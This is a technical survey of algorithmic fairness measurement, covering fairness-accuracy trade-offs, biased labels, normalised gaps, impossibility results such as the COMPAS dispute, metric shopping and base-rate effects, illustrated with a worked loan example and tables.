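Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, offer a way to test whether a particular classifier could be made fairer without losing accuracy. The analyst splits the data in two, uses one part to search for a better classifier, and uses the other to test whether that classifier is fairer, and more accurate for each group, by more than chance would explain. The analyst can also test for an improvement of a given size. Because a lucky split could mislead, the analyst repeats the procedure with many splits and takes the median p-value, which must be below 0.025, half the usual limit. The researchers proved that this makes it harder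 to get a false result by reporting only the most convenient split.

They applied the test to an algorithm that a US hospital used to enrol patients in a programme of intensive care management. They found that fairness could be improved greatly without losing accuracy, but could not establish that accuracy could be improved greatly without losing fairness.

Such a test could matter in court. In a typical American disparate-impact case, the person challenging a practice first has to show that it harms one group more. The organisation can reply that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Even then, the practice is unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose. Auerbach and colleagues designed their test to assess this last step. A lender cannot show that its own classifier faces a trade-off between fairness and accuracy merely by asserting it.

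The largest test so far concerns predictions of house prices rather than yes-or-no decisions. American counties tax homes according to their estimated value, and owners of cheap homes tend to pay too much. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, examined 26 million sales in 2,844 of the 3,007 counties. Counties with more accurate estimates tended to have fairer ones. Since counties differ in many other ways, the researchers built their own models for each county and added information about the properties step by step. This improved accuracy in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99 percent of the time.

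A model with little information makes estimates that are too close to the average. Suppose it values a $100,000 house at $150,000 and a $500,000 house at $450,000. The first owner then pays tax on 150 percent of the home's value and the second on 90 percent. More information corrects both errors. Smith and colleagues show that, if two models have the same average estimate, the more accurate one is also fairer whenever its estimates are more spread out. If its estimates are less spread out, there may be a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

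They also tested adding public census data on neighbourhoods, and estimate that this would significantly improve both accuracy and fairness in hundreds of counties. Current practice leaves a lot of room for improvement. In a 2019 survey, only 16 percent of assessors' offices used statistical models, and the most common reason for not using them was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well. It is an open question whether better models would eventually reach a point where the two goals conflict.

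New information can improve both accuracy and fairness, even for a developer already on the frontier, because it changes what the best classifier can do. But Cooper and Abrams object to proposals to collect more data only about disadvantaged groups, because many of these groups are already under closer surveillance than others. They add that the same question can burden some people more than others, as when a form asks transgender people about their gender. Using public statistics about neighbourhoods is less of a problem than asking new questions about individuals.

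### Accuracy measured against biased labels

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the truth, but in practice it is measured as agreement with the labels in the evaluation dataset. Cooper and Abrams give the example of American lenders that refused qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A classifier that approves such applicants is right about them, but each approval counts as an error in the evaluation. Cooper and Abrams call a trade-off between fairness and this kind of accuracy "tautological", because the labels used to measure accuracy already reflect the past unfairness.

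Suppose that 50 people in each group of the loan example would repay, but the records wrongly mark 30 of those in B as defaulters. The table compares four classifiers:

| | Accepted in A and B | Accuracy by the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50, 20 | 100% | 85% |
| Also accepts the 30 people wrongly marked | 50, 50 | 85% | 100% |
| Also accepts 30 others in B at random | 50, 50 | 85% | 81% |
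| Refuses 30 good applicants in A | 20, 20 | 85% | 70% |

("Others" in the third row are any of the 80 people in B whom the records mark as defaulters.)

Each way of equalising acceptance lowers accuracy by the same 15 points as before when measured against the recorded labels. Against the true labels, one raises accuracy by 15 points and the other two lower it by 4 and 15. Biased labels can therefore make a fairer classifier look less accurate than it is, but it is more accurate only if it accepts the right people.

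Comparing true positive rates has the same problem. Measured against the records, the classifier in the first row has a true positive rate of 100 percent in both groups. But it accepts only 20 of the 50 people in B who would repay, so its actual true positive rate in B is 40 percent.

*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) tested the effect in experiments where the researchers knew the true labels. In one, they generated all the data and made the true labels independent of group. In another, they took the COMPAS data, treated its record of who reoffended as the truth, and selected cases so that both groups had the same base rate. They then changed some labels to disadvantage one group and trained classifiers on the altered data.

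The fairer classifiers were often less accurate when scored on the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored on the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias. The researchers had assumed that the groups were equal, which gave fairness a good chance of improving accuracy. They point out that this assumption didn't guarantee the result, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair.

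On the COMPAS data with the original difference in base rates, requiring equal acceptance lowered true accuracy when there was little label bias and raised it only when there was a lot.

When truly positive members of one group were less likely to get into the training data, two fairness methods that relied on those data overcorrected and favoured that group. A third method, which equalised acceptance rates on a large set of unlabelled cases without this sampling bias, stayed accurate and fair.

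In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) imagine a fair world that we can observe only through biased data, and ask when a fairness method recovers the classifier that would be right in that world. They assume that the chance of a label being changed depends only on a person's true label and group. The probability that someone has a positive label in the data is then a linear function of their true probability of a positive label, with a different function for each group.

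In the loan example, 30 of the 50 good applicants in B have the wrong label. If the errors fell on them at random, every true probability in B would be multiplied by 0.4, and someone with a 90 percent chance of repaying would appear to have a 36 percent chance. The order of applicants within B wouldn't change, so a lender could correct the bias by lowering B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 and leaving A's alone.

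An ordinary fairness method won't do this. With equal groups, the formulas given earlier raise A's threshold by as much as they lower B's. If the correct thresholds would accept equal shares of both groups, the method leaves B's threshold above 0.2 and A's above 0.5. It then accepts too few people in both groups, even though their acceptance rates are equal. Favier and colleagues likewise conclude that minimising a fairness measure doesn't always lead to the fairest result, and that the right method depends on how the bias arose.

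How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. If they record past decisions, such as whom a company hired, they may well reflect discrimination. Labels can also mislead by recording something other than what the user wants to know. Favier and colleagues cite a widely used American health care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A record of whether a borrower repaid is less open to this objection, but it exists only for people who got a loan.

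The data alone can't show whether an apparent loss of accuracy is really a gain. If the records mark 20 people in B as good applicants, the number in B who would repay could be 20, but it could also be 50. Anyone who claims a gain needs other evidence, such as a trial that lends to some of the people the records mark as defaulters.

Cooper and Abrams also object to the usual phrase "cost of fairness", since one could equally well speak of the "cost of accuracy". The usual phrase implies that only fairness needs to be justified.

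### Comparing classifiers that accept different numbers of people

Accuracy and the acceptance gap can mislead even when every label is correct. In the Adult data, about 25 percent of people have a high income, so a classifier that predicts a low income for everybody is about 75 percent accurate and has no gap, although it has learned nothing. More generally, as the acceptance rate approaches 0 or 100 percent, the gap shrinks and accuracy approaches what random guessing would achieve.

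Žliobaitė therefore recommends adjusting both figures for the acceptance rate. For accuracy she uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a classifier improves on random guessing at the same acceptance rate. If b is the base rate over everyone, r the acceptance rate and Acc the accuracy, then

R = b r + (1 − b)(1 − r)

κ = (Acc − R) / (1 − R)

where R is the accuracy of random guessing. Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance, including one that accepts everybody.

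She divides the gap by the largest gap possible at that acceptance rate. The worst case is a queue in which everybody from the favoured group comes before anyone from the other group. Suppose the favoured group is a share q of the population. If the classifier accepts fewer people than that group contains, the largest gap is r/q, because it accepts nobody else. If it accepts more, it takes the whole favoured group and refuses only people in the other, so the largest gap is (1 − r)/(1 − q). The formulas are

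d_max = min( r/q, (1 − r)/(1 − q) )

normalised gap = (acceptance rate in the favoured group − acceptance rate in the other) / d_max

The loan classifier accepts 34.5 percent of all applicants, so its largest possible gap is 69 points. Its actual gap of 21 points gives a normalised gap of 0.30. Random guessing at that acceptance rate would be 54.65 percent accurate, so the classifier's accuracy of 86.5 percent gives a kappa of 0.70.

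Žliobaitė compared several classifiers on the Adult data, with men as the favoured group. Naive Bayes is a simple method that treats each input as a separate piece of evidence. "Massaged" means that she changed some labels before training, from high income to low for the lowest-ranked men and from low to high for an equal number of the highest-ranked women. All figures are percentages:

| | Acceptance rate | Accuracy | Gap | Kappa | Normalised gap |
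|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels themselves | 24.7 | 100 | 19.9 | 100 | 54.4 |
| Naive Bayes, using sex | 15.4 | 81.9 | 13.5 | 44.2 | 59.7 |
| Naive Bayes, massaged | 15.4 | 81.5 | 6.8 | 43.3 | 29.7 |
| Logistic regression, not using sex | 20.1 | 84.9 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| Logistic regression, massaged | 22.1 | 83.5 | 6.9 | 53.9 | 21.3 |

Naive Bayes looks fairer than the data it learned from by the raw gap, which falls from 19.9 points to 13.5, but less fair by the normalised gap, which rises from 54.4 to 59.7. It accepts far fewer people, which lowers the largest possible gap from about 37 points to 23. Roughly 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women are accepted in the labels, compared with 20 and 6 percent under Naive Bayes. The raw gap narrowed because both rates fell, and women's fell by the larger proportion.

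The two massaged classifiers have almost the same raw gap. After normalisation, the logistic regression is clearly fairer, and its lead grows from 2 points of accuracy to more than 10 points of kappa.

The table also shows that massaging lowered the logistic regression's gap by 10.7 points and its accuracy by 1.4 points. About a third of the people in the data are women, so a perfect classifier would have lost about 3.5 points of accuracy for the same reduction in the gap. The logistic regression lost less because it had borderline cases to change.

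Normalising isn't always appropriate. Žliobaitė notes that the raw figures are already comparable if a budget fixes the number of people to accept. Applicants can also easily understand a raw gap as the difference between two groups' chances of acceptance, whereas a normalised gap compares the classifier with a hypothetical worst case. Normalising is most useful when the decision-maker can choose how many people to accept, because a lender could otherwise reduce its raw gap by making fewer loans.

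## Choosing the performance metric for the application

The fourth requirement is that a measure of unfairness should work with whichever performance metric matters for the application. Balayn and colleagues leave that choice to the practitioner. The choice affects the result because the same decisions can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. The loan classifier, for instance, has no gap in true positive rate but has gaps of 21 points in acceptance rate and 22 points in precision.

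### Why the metrics conflict

When base rates differ between groups, there is almost never a useful classifier for the lender in which all of these rates are equal across groups.

Take acceptance first. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), a group with base rate p has an acceptance rate of

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The gap in acceptance is therefore the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the loan example that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. It disappears only if the two rates are equal, meaning that the classifier accepts defaulters as often as people who repay, as a coin flip would.

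The conflict with precision takes one more step. In a group with base rate p, the classifier correctly accepts a share p × TPR of all members and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between the two, because for every correct acceptance there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to show why the criteria conflict. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, everything on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the lender wants to raise precision in B to the 89 percent it has in A, while still lending to 16 of the 20 good applicants there. It can then make only 2 bad loans in B instead of 8, which lowers the false positive rate in B to 2.5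 percent while the rate in A stays at 10 percent.

Equal base rates remove the problem. So does a classifier with no false positives, because both sides of the equation are then zero. Examples include a perfect classifier and a cautious lender that approves half the good applicants in each group and no bad ones. The lender's refusals would still be correct more often in group B (80 of 90) than in group A (50 of 75), so it would not fully meet sufficiency.

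Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated in each group and to have the same average in both groups for truly positive people, and likewise for truly negative people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If truly positive people average x and truly negative people average y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, which means y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, whether people or a program assign the scores.

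The best-known case is the dispute over COMPAS, in which the positive label meant high risk. ProPublica found that COMPAS gave this label to Black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as to white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that the label was right about equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data Chouldechova used, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even if precision and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

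Few people insist on gaps of exactly zero, though. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Still, in *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of true positive rate, false positive rate and precision that two groups can have if each gap may be as large as 5 points, and found many as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points.

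Even the loan example, with a difference of 30 points, has solutions. If the lender made the same good loans but only 3 bad ones in A and 2 in B, the groups would differ by 3.5 points in false positive rate and 4.1 points in precision. The lender would need a much better classifier to do this, since the present one makes 13 bad loans. The acceptance gap would also grow to 25 points.

Bell and colleagues also searched real datasets for lists of people who could be selected with small gaps in all three rates, allowing 30 percent of the selections to be wrong. Lists of any length worked for Taiwanese bank customers grouped by sex, whose base rates were 21 and 24 percent. Only lists covering 5 to 10 percent of people worked for Bangladeshi diabetes patients, whose base rates were 90 percent among women and 45 percent among men. They found no such lists for a German exam in Ukraine, where base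 rates were 27 percent in the countryside and 9 percent in towns. The search used the true labels, so it shows where suitable lists exist but not whether a classifier could find them.

### Three ways to adapt a measure

The simplest way is to choose one metric, calculate it for each group and take the gap or the spread. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) suggest starting from the mistake that does the most harm. In cancer diagnosis that is the false negative, because a missed patient goes untreated. For a school that predicts which pupils will do well, it is the false positive, because a struggling pupil who is predicted to do well gets no help. But a single rate ignores the other mistakes. If every bad applicant in B got a loan and none in A did, the loan classifier's true positive rates would not change, so by that metric it would look just as fair.

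#### Averaging several metrics

Balayn and colleagues also let the evaluator combine metrics "by averaging the results", and here the order of the steps matters. Suppose a classifier has these rates:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 30 points in favour of group 1 |
| True negative rate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 30 points in favour of group 2 |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

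If the evaluator averages each group's rates and then compares the groups, the two gaps cancel and the classifier looks perfectly fair. If the evaluator instead averages the absolute values of the gaps, the result is 30 points. The spread is likewise 0 if the averaging comes first and 0.15 if it comes last.

AI Fairness 360, IBM's software toolkit, offers both a signed and an unsigned average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Majumder and colleagues reached opposite conclusions with them on records of 297 heart patients, after reweighting the training data to make the classifier fairer. With "no disease" as the positive label, older patients had a true positive rate 13 percentage points higher than younger ones and a false positive rate 13 points lower. The signed average was −0.06, inside the toolkit's tolerance of 0.1, and the unsigned average was 0.106, just outside it. (These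 are medians over 25 runs, so the averages don't match the gaps exactly.) The gaps offset each other in the signed average, which is especially misleading here because both meant that the classifier was more accurate for older patients.

Averaging dilutes a large gap even when the gaps are absolute values. If one metric has a gap of 40 points and three others have none, the average is 10. Reporting the largest gap avoids this.

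#### Starting from the cost of each mistake

An evaluator can also measure what the mistakes cost. Suppose refusing a good applicant costs 1 unit and making a bad loan costs r units. Per 100 applicants, the loan classifier's mistakes cost 10 + 5r units in A and 4 + 8r units in B. These costs are equal when r is 2. Mistakes cost more in A when r is lower and more in B when r is higher.

The threshold also matters. Suppose that with a stricter threshold, the lender refuses 20 good applicants in A and 8 in B, and makes 1 bad loan in A and 2 in B. The costs are 20 + r for A and 8 + 2r for B, which are equal only when r is 12.

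| Cost of a bad loan (r) | Original threshold: A, B | Stricter threshold: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, 12 | 21, 10 |
| 2 | 20, 20 | 22, 12 |
| 6 | 40, 52 | 26, 20 |
| 15 | 85, 124 | 35, 38 |

At a ratio of 6, group B does worse under the original threshold and group A does worse under the stricter one.

People often know the ratio only roughly. For criminal risk scores, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing someone who reoffends is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the lender were equally unsure about bad loans, it couldn't say which group the stricter threshold serves worse. It would also have to decide whose costs to count, as with benefit functions.

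The harm from a classifier's errors can sometimes be measured in natural units, such as months in prison, which are easier to judge than percentage points. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, the average difference in sentences between two groups is that amount times the gap in how often they get the label. Suppose the label adds 10 months and the groups' false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points. Then, among people who would not have reoffended, one group serves 2 months more on average.

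Accounting for costs doesn't remove the incompatibility, however. At a ratio of 1, mistakes cost 15 units per 100 applicants in A and 12 in B, so A seems to do worse. But if each good loan earns 1 unit, perfect lending would earn 50 units in A and only 20 in B. Mistakes lose 30 percent of the possible gain in A and 60 percent in B, so B seems to do worse by this measure. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves similar impossibility results for utility measures that are scaled differently.

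### How far metrics agree in practice

By 2021 there were so many metrics that Majumder and colleagues suspected duplication. They took 30, trained classifiers on seven datasets with and without two methods for reducing unfairness, and repeated each experiment 25 times. They grouped the metrics whose scores rose and fell together. The 26 metrics for classifiers formed seven clusters, and the four for datasets formed three. They advised deciding which kinds of fairness matter and testing one metric from each relevant cluster.

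With the toolkit's tolerances, the share of the 26 classifier metrics by which an ordinary model counted as unfair ranged from 23 percent for data on student grades to 77 percent for data on *Titanic* passengers.

Some of this disagreement is superficial. One of the 26 metrics was the overall acceptance rate, which doesn't compare groups at all and failed on every dataset. Six were between-group inequality indices, which passed 40 times out of 42. These indices tend to be small numbers (in the loan example, an acceptance gap of 21 points gives only 0.046), so a tolerance of 0.1 is very lenient. Other conflicts are harder to dismiss. On the Adult income data, reweighting moved 13 metrics towards their ideal value and 13 away from it. One metric per cluster is also not always enough. On the Adult data, the gap in true positive rates failed and the gap in false positive rates passed, although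 both belonged to the same cluster.

When a decision has more than two outcomes, the evaluator must also choose how to handle them. Evaluators often compare one class with all the rest so that they can use a two-class metric. To measure how much this can miss, Grazioso and colleagues sorted people in the Adult data into three classes by income and education, and trained a classifier to predict the class. Their full measure is the largest difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicts any one class, and it came to 32 percentage points. Looking only at the class with low income and low education gave 5 points, while looking only at the class with low income and high education gave 32.

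Across the experiments, the two-class shortcut understated gaps by up to 40 points. Some understatement was inevitable because the full measure takes the largest gap over all classes, which a single class can at most match. On the Adult predictions, making all three comparisons and reporting the largest would have given the full gap in acceptance rates. The shortcut can also overstate a gap. In data on whether students drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, a classifier trained only to separate the enrolled from the rest had an accuracy gap of 40 points, compared with 24 for the three-class version.

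A number for how much fairness metrics disagree would be useful. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index that combines how far metrics differ in the values they give to groups and in how they rank them, with 0 for complete agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for one face recognition model and between 0.99 and 1.05 for another. However, Alsayed grouped people by the first letters of their names as a stand-in for demographic groups.

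Much of the reported disagreement may come from comparing accuracy, where high is good, with false positive rate and false negative rate, where high is bad. In the paper's sample figures, all three put the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The formula gives 0.91 for those figures if high accuracy is ranked alongside high error rates, and 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate.

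Agreement between metrics wouldn't prove that their results are right either. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) planted known biases in data for predicting which Americans would sign up for a state agency's services, and tried six metrics. When Black and white people had equal base rates, the data without planted bias scored best on all six. When base rates differed, all six indicated considerable bias even in the data without planted bias, so none could distinguish discrimination from a genuine difference between the groups.

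### Picking the metric that flatters the model

A developer who is free to choose the metric can choose it after seeing the results. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a classifier to predict how much health care Americans would use, and scored it with 12 metrics. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people, so a dishonest developer could have supported either claim by publishing only one of the results.

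Developers can manipulate the choice of groups in the same way. The health data had 134 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone was widowed, and with that many comparisons some gaps will appear by chance. The usual correction requires stronger evidence as the number of attributes tested increases. The gap in true positive rates by race was 12.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8 when race was tested alone. After correction for 134 attributes, the interval included zero. The correction protects against false alarms, but it also gives developers a reason to add irrelevant attributes until a real gap is no longer significant. Developers should therefore choose both the groups and the metric in advance.

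Grazioso and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act leaves the choice of metric to providers, technical standards and, ultimately, how courts interpret discrimination law. A provider could formally meet its duty to examine bias by using a two-class assessment for a decision with many classes.

Regulators could end metric shopping by imposing a single metric, but it would be wrong for many applications. Equal acceptance rates may suit hiring, but in a hospital they would mean diagnosing a disease equally often in groups that have it at different rates. The fourth requirement is therefore sound, and the better remedies still allow a choice of metric but make it earlier and more visible.

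Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers justify the metric and the groups before they analyse the data, and publish confidence intervals with the results. In the long run, they favour registering the plan in advance, as researchers in psychology and medicine do. That works well for published studies. But a company testing a private model could run the analysis first and register the plan afterwards. To prevent this, an outsider would have to control access to the test data.

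They see arguments for and against reporting every metric. Contradictory scores can make fairness look like a matter of taste, and metrics that don't suit the application add to the confusion. But full reporting exposes the assumptions behind a favourable score and lets the people affected apply the standard they care about. For a two-class decision, the developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches with little effort by naming and defending one main metric and publishing the four counts of the confusion matrix for each group. Anybody can then work out the other rates, or total the mistakes with false positives and false negatives weighted at any ratio.

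After choosing a metric, the evaluator can still decide whom to test and how to group them. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They scored each model's predictions in 28 ways, always using the same metric, the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. They compared racial groups separately or merged all but the largest into one "minority", kept or left out some groups, and used the whole test set or one of six parts of it, such as Los Angeles. For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

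Very small groups probably explain much of that, because a rate calculated from a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1. The two smallest racial categories together made up 0.33 percent of the training data. Merging them with others makes the score more stable but can hide how the classifier treats them. Simson and colleagues propose calculating the score under every plausible combination of choices and looking at the whole distribution. A developer who reports a gap of 0.05 would also have to show that other reasonable evaluations of the same model give a gap of 0.9.

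## How the evaluation dataset enters the score

The third requirement is that a measure of unfairness be independent of the evaluation dataset. No measure can meet this literally, because an evaluator has to calculate the score from some set of cases. Balayn and colleagues claim only that their method gives comparable values for datasets made up of the same kinds of groups.

The same classifier can get different unfairness scores on different datasets. The datasets can differ in group sizes, the groups' base rates, the mix of easy and hard cases, and the total number of cases. A measure can be unaffected by one of these differences and very sensitive to another.

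### Group sizes

A rate is a share of a group, so it doesn't depend on how large the group is. If the loan example had 1,000 applicants in B instead of 100, in the same proportions, every gap would stay the same. But accuracy over all applicants would rise from 86.5 to 87.7 percent, because the classifier is slightly more accurate in B.

Group sizes also matter when the evaluator compares a group with everybody else. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes this comparison as common practice. Suppose three groups have acceptance rates of 50, 40 and 20 percent. If the first two are the same size, the third is 25 points behind everybody else. If the second is nine times as large as the first, the third is only 21 points behind, although no group's rate has changed.

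Some measures, such as the between-group entropy index, deliberately include group size. Another method multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A 40-percentage-point gap affecting 1 percent of the population then scores 0.004, which is lower than the 0.01 scored by a 2-point gap affecting half the population. Ferrara and colleagues cite the objection that this weighting gives small groups little protection, even from severe unfairness.

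### Base rates

The earlier formula for a group's acceptance rate, which uses its base rate p, true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), can be split into the truly positive people accepted and the truly negative people accepted:

acceptance rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Precision is the first term divided by the whole sum.

For group B in the loan example, the acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 24 percent. Now suppose the lender tests the same classifier on new applicants, and half of those in B would repay. The acceptance rate becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 45 percent, exactly as in A. The table compares B with A, whose base rate stays at 50 percent:

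| B's base rate | B's acceptance rate | Acceptance gap | B's precision | Precision gap | Gaps in true and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 21 points | 0.67 | 22 points | 0 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 21 points in B's favour | 0.97 | 8 points in B's favour | 0 |

An auditor who compared acceptance rates or precision would find the classifier unfair to A, unfair to B, or fair, depending on who had applied.

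Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse this as distribution shift, a difference between the data used for evaluation and the cases met in use. In their example, a disease becomes more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. They assume that the proportions of truly positive and truly negative people in each group can change, but that the classifier's inputs have the same distribution as before within each of these categories. An unchanged classifier will then have the same false positive and false negative rates in each group.

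The acceptance gap usually does change. If the base rates of A and B change by d_A and d_B, the gap changes by

d_A × (TPR_A − FPR_A) − d_B × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

In the loan example, both brackets equal 0.7, so the gap stays at 21 points if both base rates rise by 10 points. If both rise by half, to 75 and 30 percent, the gap grows to 31.5 points. Proportional changes can therefore affect the gap, although a remark in the paper suggests they are harmless. A classifier that is no better than chance has brackets of zero, so its acceptance gap doesn't change with the base rates.

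Precision is more sensitive to the base rate when the outcome is rare. With the loan classifier's error rates, raising the base rate from 2 to 5 percent raises precision from 14 to 30 percent, while raising it from 50 to 80 percent adds only 8 points. Two tests for a rare outcome can therefore give quite different precision even if their base rates are close.

If only base rates have changed, the evaluator doesn't need new labels to update the score. Asiaee and Aryan prove that old labelled data and new unlabelled cases are enough. The simplest method is to solve the acceptance formula for the base rate:

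p = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the classifier starts accepting 38 percent of applicants in B. Their base rate must then be about 40 percent (0.28/0.7), and precision in B about 84 percent.

*Fairness Through the Lens of Proportional Equality* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2019) requires a fairness notion to be unaffected by changes in the groups' base rates. It proposes that the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates should be close to the ratio of their base rates. On the COMPAS data, the ratio of base rates was 0.76. The ratio of acceptance rates was 0.46 for an ordinary classifier and 0.76 for one built to meet the condition. Across three datasets, the latter's accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the ordinary classifier's.

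The target in this measure changes with the evaluation data, but the score still depends on the data. In the loan example, the ratio of base rates is 0.40 and the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.53, so the score is their difference, 0.13. When B's base rate rises to 50 percent, both ratios are 1 and the score is zero.

It is possible to remove the base rate from precision altogether. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for testing medical models, include an existing measure called precision gain:

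precision gain = (precision − p) / ((1 − p) × precision)

This comes to 0.875 for both A and B, despite their different precision. The formula reduces to 1 − FPR/TPR, so it depends only on error rates. The lender can therefore no longer use it to find what share of borrowers will repay, which was the reason for looking at precision. The acceptance gap also has to depend on who is applying, because that affects how many loans each group will get. Precision and the acceptance gap describe a classifier together with a population, and an evaluator should report them with the base rates.

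Accuracy depends on base rates too, unless the classifier is equally accurate for truly positive and truly negative people. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions and found significant differences in accuracy between groups of patients. These seemed to come mainly from how common malignant lesions were in each group. ROC AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, doesn't depend on the base rate, and it did not differ significantly between the groups.

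But ROC AUC also does not depend on the threshold. In a second test, on chest X-rays, the same researchers found no significant difference in ROC AUC between racial groups, but the model wrongly cleared patients who had a finding at significantly different rates across the groups. A single threshold had produced different error rates in groups with similar curves, and an evaluator who used only ROC AUC would have missed the difference.

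### Easy and hard cases

A change in base rates leaves error rates the same only if the mix of people within each class stays the same. Suppose the classifier accepts 95 percent of good applicants in B with long credit records and 35 percent of those with short ones. If three quarters have long records, the true positive rate is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35, or 80 percent. If only half do, it is 65 percent. The gap with A, whose rate is 80 percent, grows from 0 to 15 points, although B's base rate and the acceptance rate for each kind of applicant haven't changed.

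Groups can have different error rates even if the lender knows everyone's exact chance of repaying and applies the same threshold to all. Take two groups of 100. In one, half the people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and half have a 10 percent chance. In the other, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. Both base rates are 50 percent, and the lender accepts everyone with a chance above 50:

| | Would repay and get a loan | True positive rate | Would default and get a loan | False positive rate |
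|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of 90 and 10 percent | 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 5 of 50 | 0.10 |
| Chances of 60 and 40 percent | 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 20 of 50 | 0.40 |

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) concludes from cases like this that gaps in error rates reflect the distribution of risk in each group more than the quality of the decisions. The errors still do harm, though, and the lender might separate the second group's applicants better if it had more information about them.

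Doctors have called this problem the spectrum effect since 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases are the upper end of a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and that tests mostly misjudge people close to the cut-off. A pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where most people are either clearly pregnant or clearly not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. In simulations where 20 percent of people were ill, a test detected 85 percent of cases when many people were near the cut-off and 98 percent when ill and healthy people formed two well-separated clusters.

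The spectrum effect also weakens the guarantee for error rates, because the base rate and the mix of cases often change together. If everyone's blood sugar falls a little, fewer people are diabetic, and a larger share of those who still are lie just above the cut-off. In another simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, shifting the whole population in this way changed both error rates by around 30 percent. They also cite a review of medical tests in which about a third of 23 meta-analyses showed a significant association between how common the disease was and the test's error rates. A recession that pushes all borrowers closer to default would probably have a similar effect. The theorem of Asiaee and Aryan would then not apply, because it assumes that good borrowers look the same as before.

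*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to groups within one dataset. Under label shift, groups differ only in their base rates, while under presentation shift they have the same base rate but the features of people in the same class are distributed differently across groups. Label shift leaves error rates equal for any model that doesn't use group membership, however inaccurate the model is. The best model that does use it will generally have unequal error rates, because it requires stronger evidence to predict a positive in a group where positives are rarer. Presentation shift can produce unequal error rates whether or not the model uses group membership.

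One proposal is to compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. Suppose that half of B's good applicants have short records but only a quarter of A's do, and that in both groups the classifier accepts 35 percent of good applicants with short records and 95 percent of the rest. The true positive rate is then 65 percent in B and 80 percent in A. To assess B, the evaluator gives more weight to applicants with short records until they make up half of all good applicants, as they do in B. The reweighted population also has a true positive rate of 65 percent, so the mix of records explains the whole gap between the groups.

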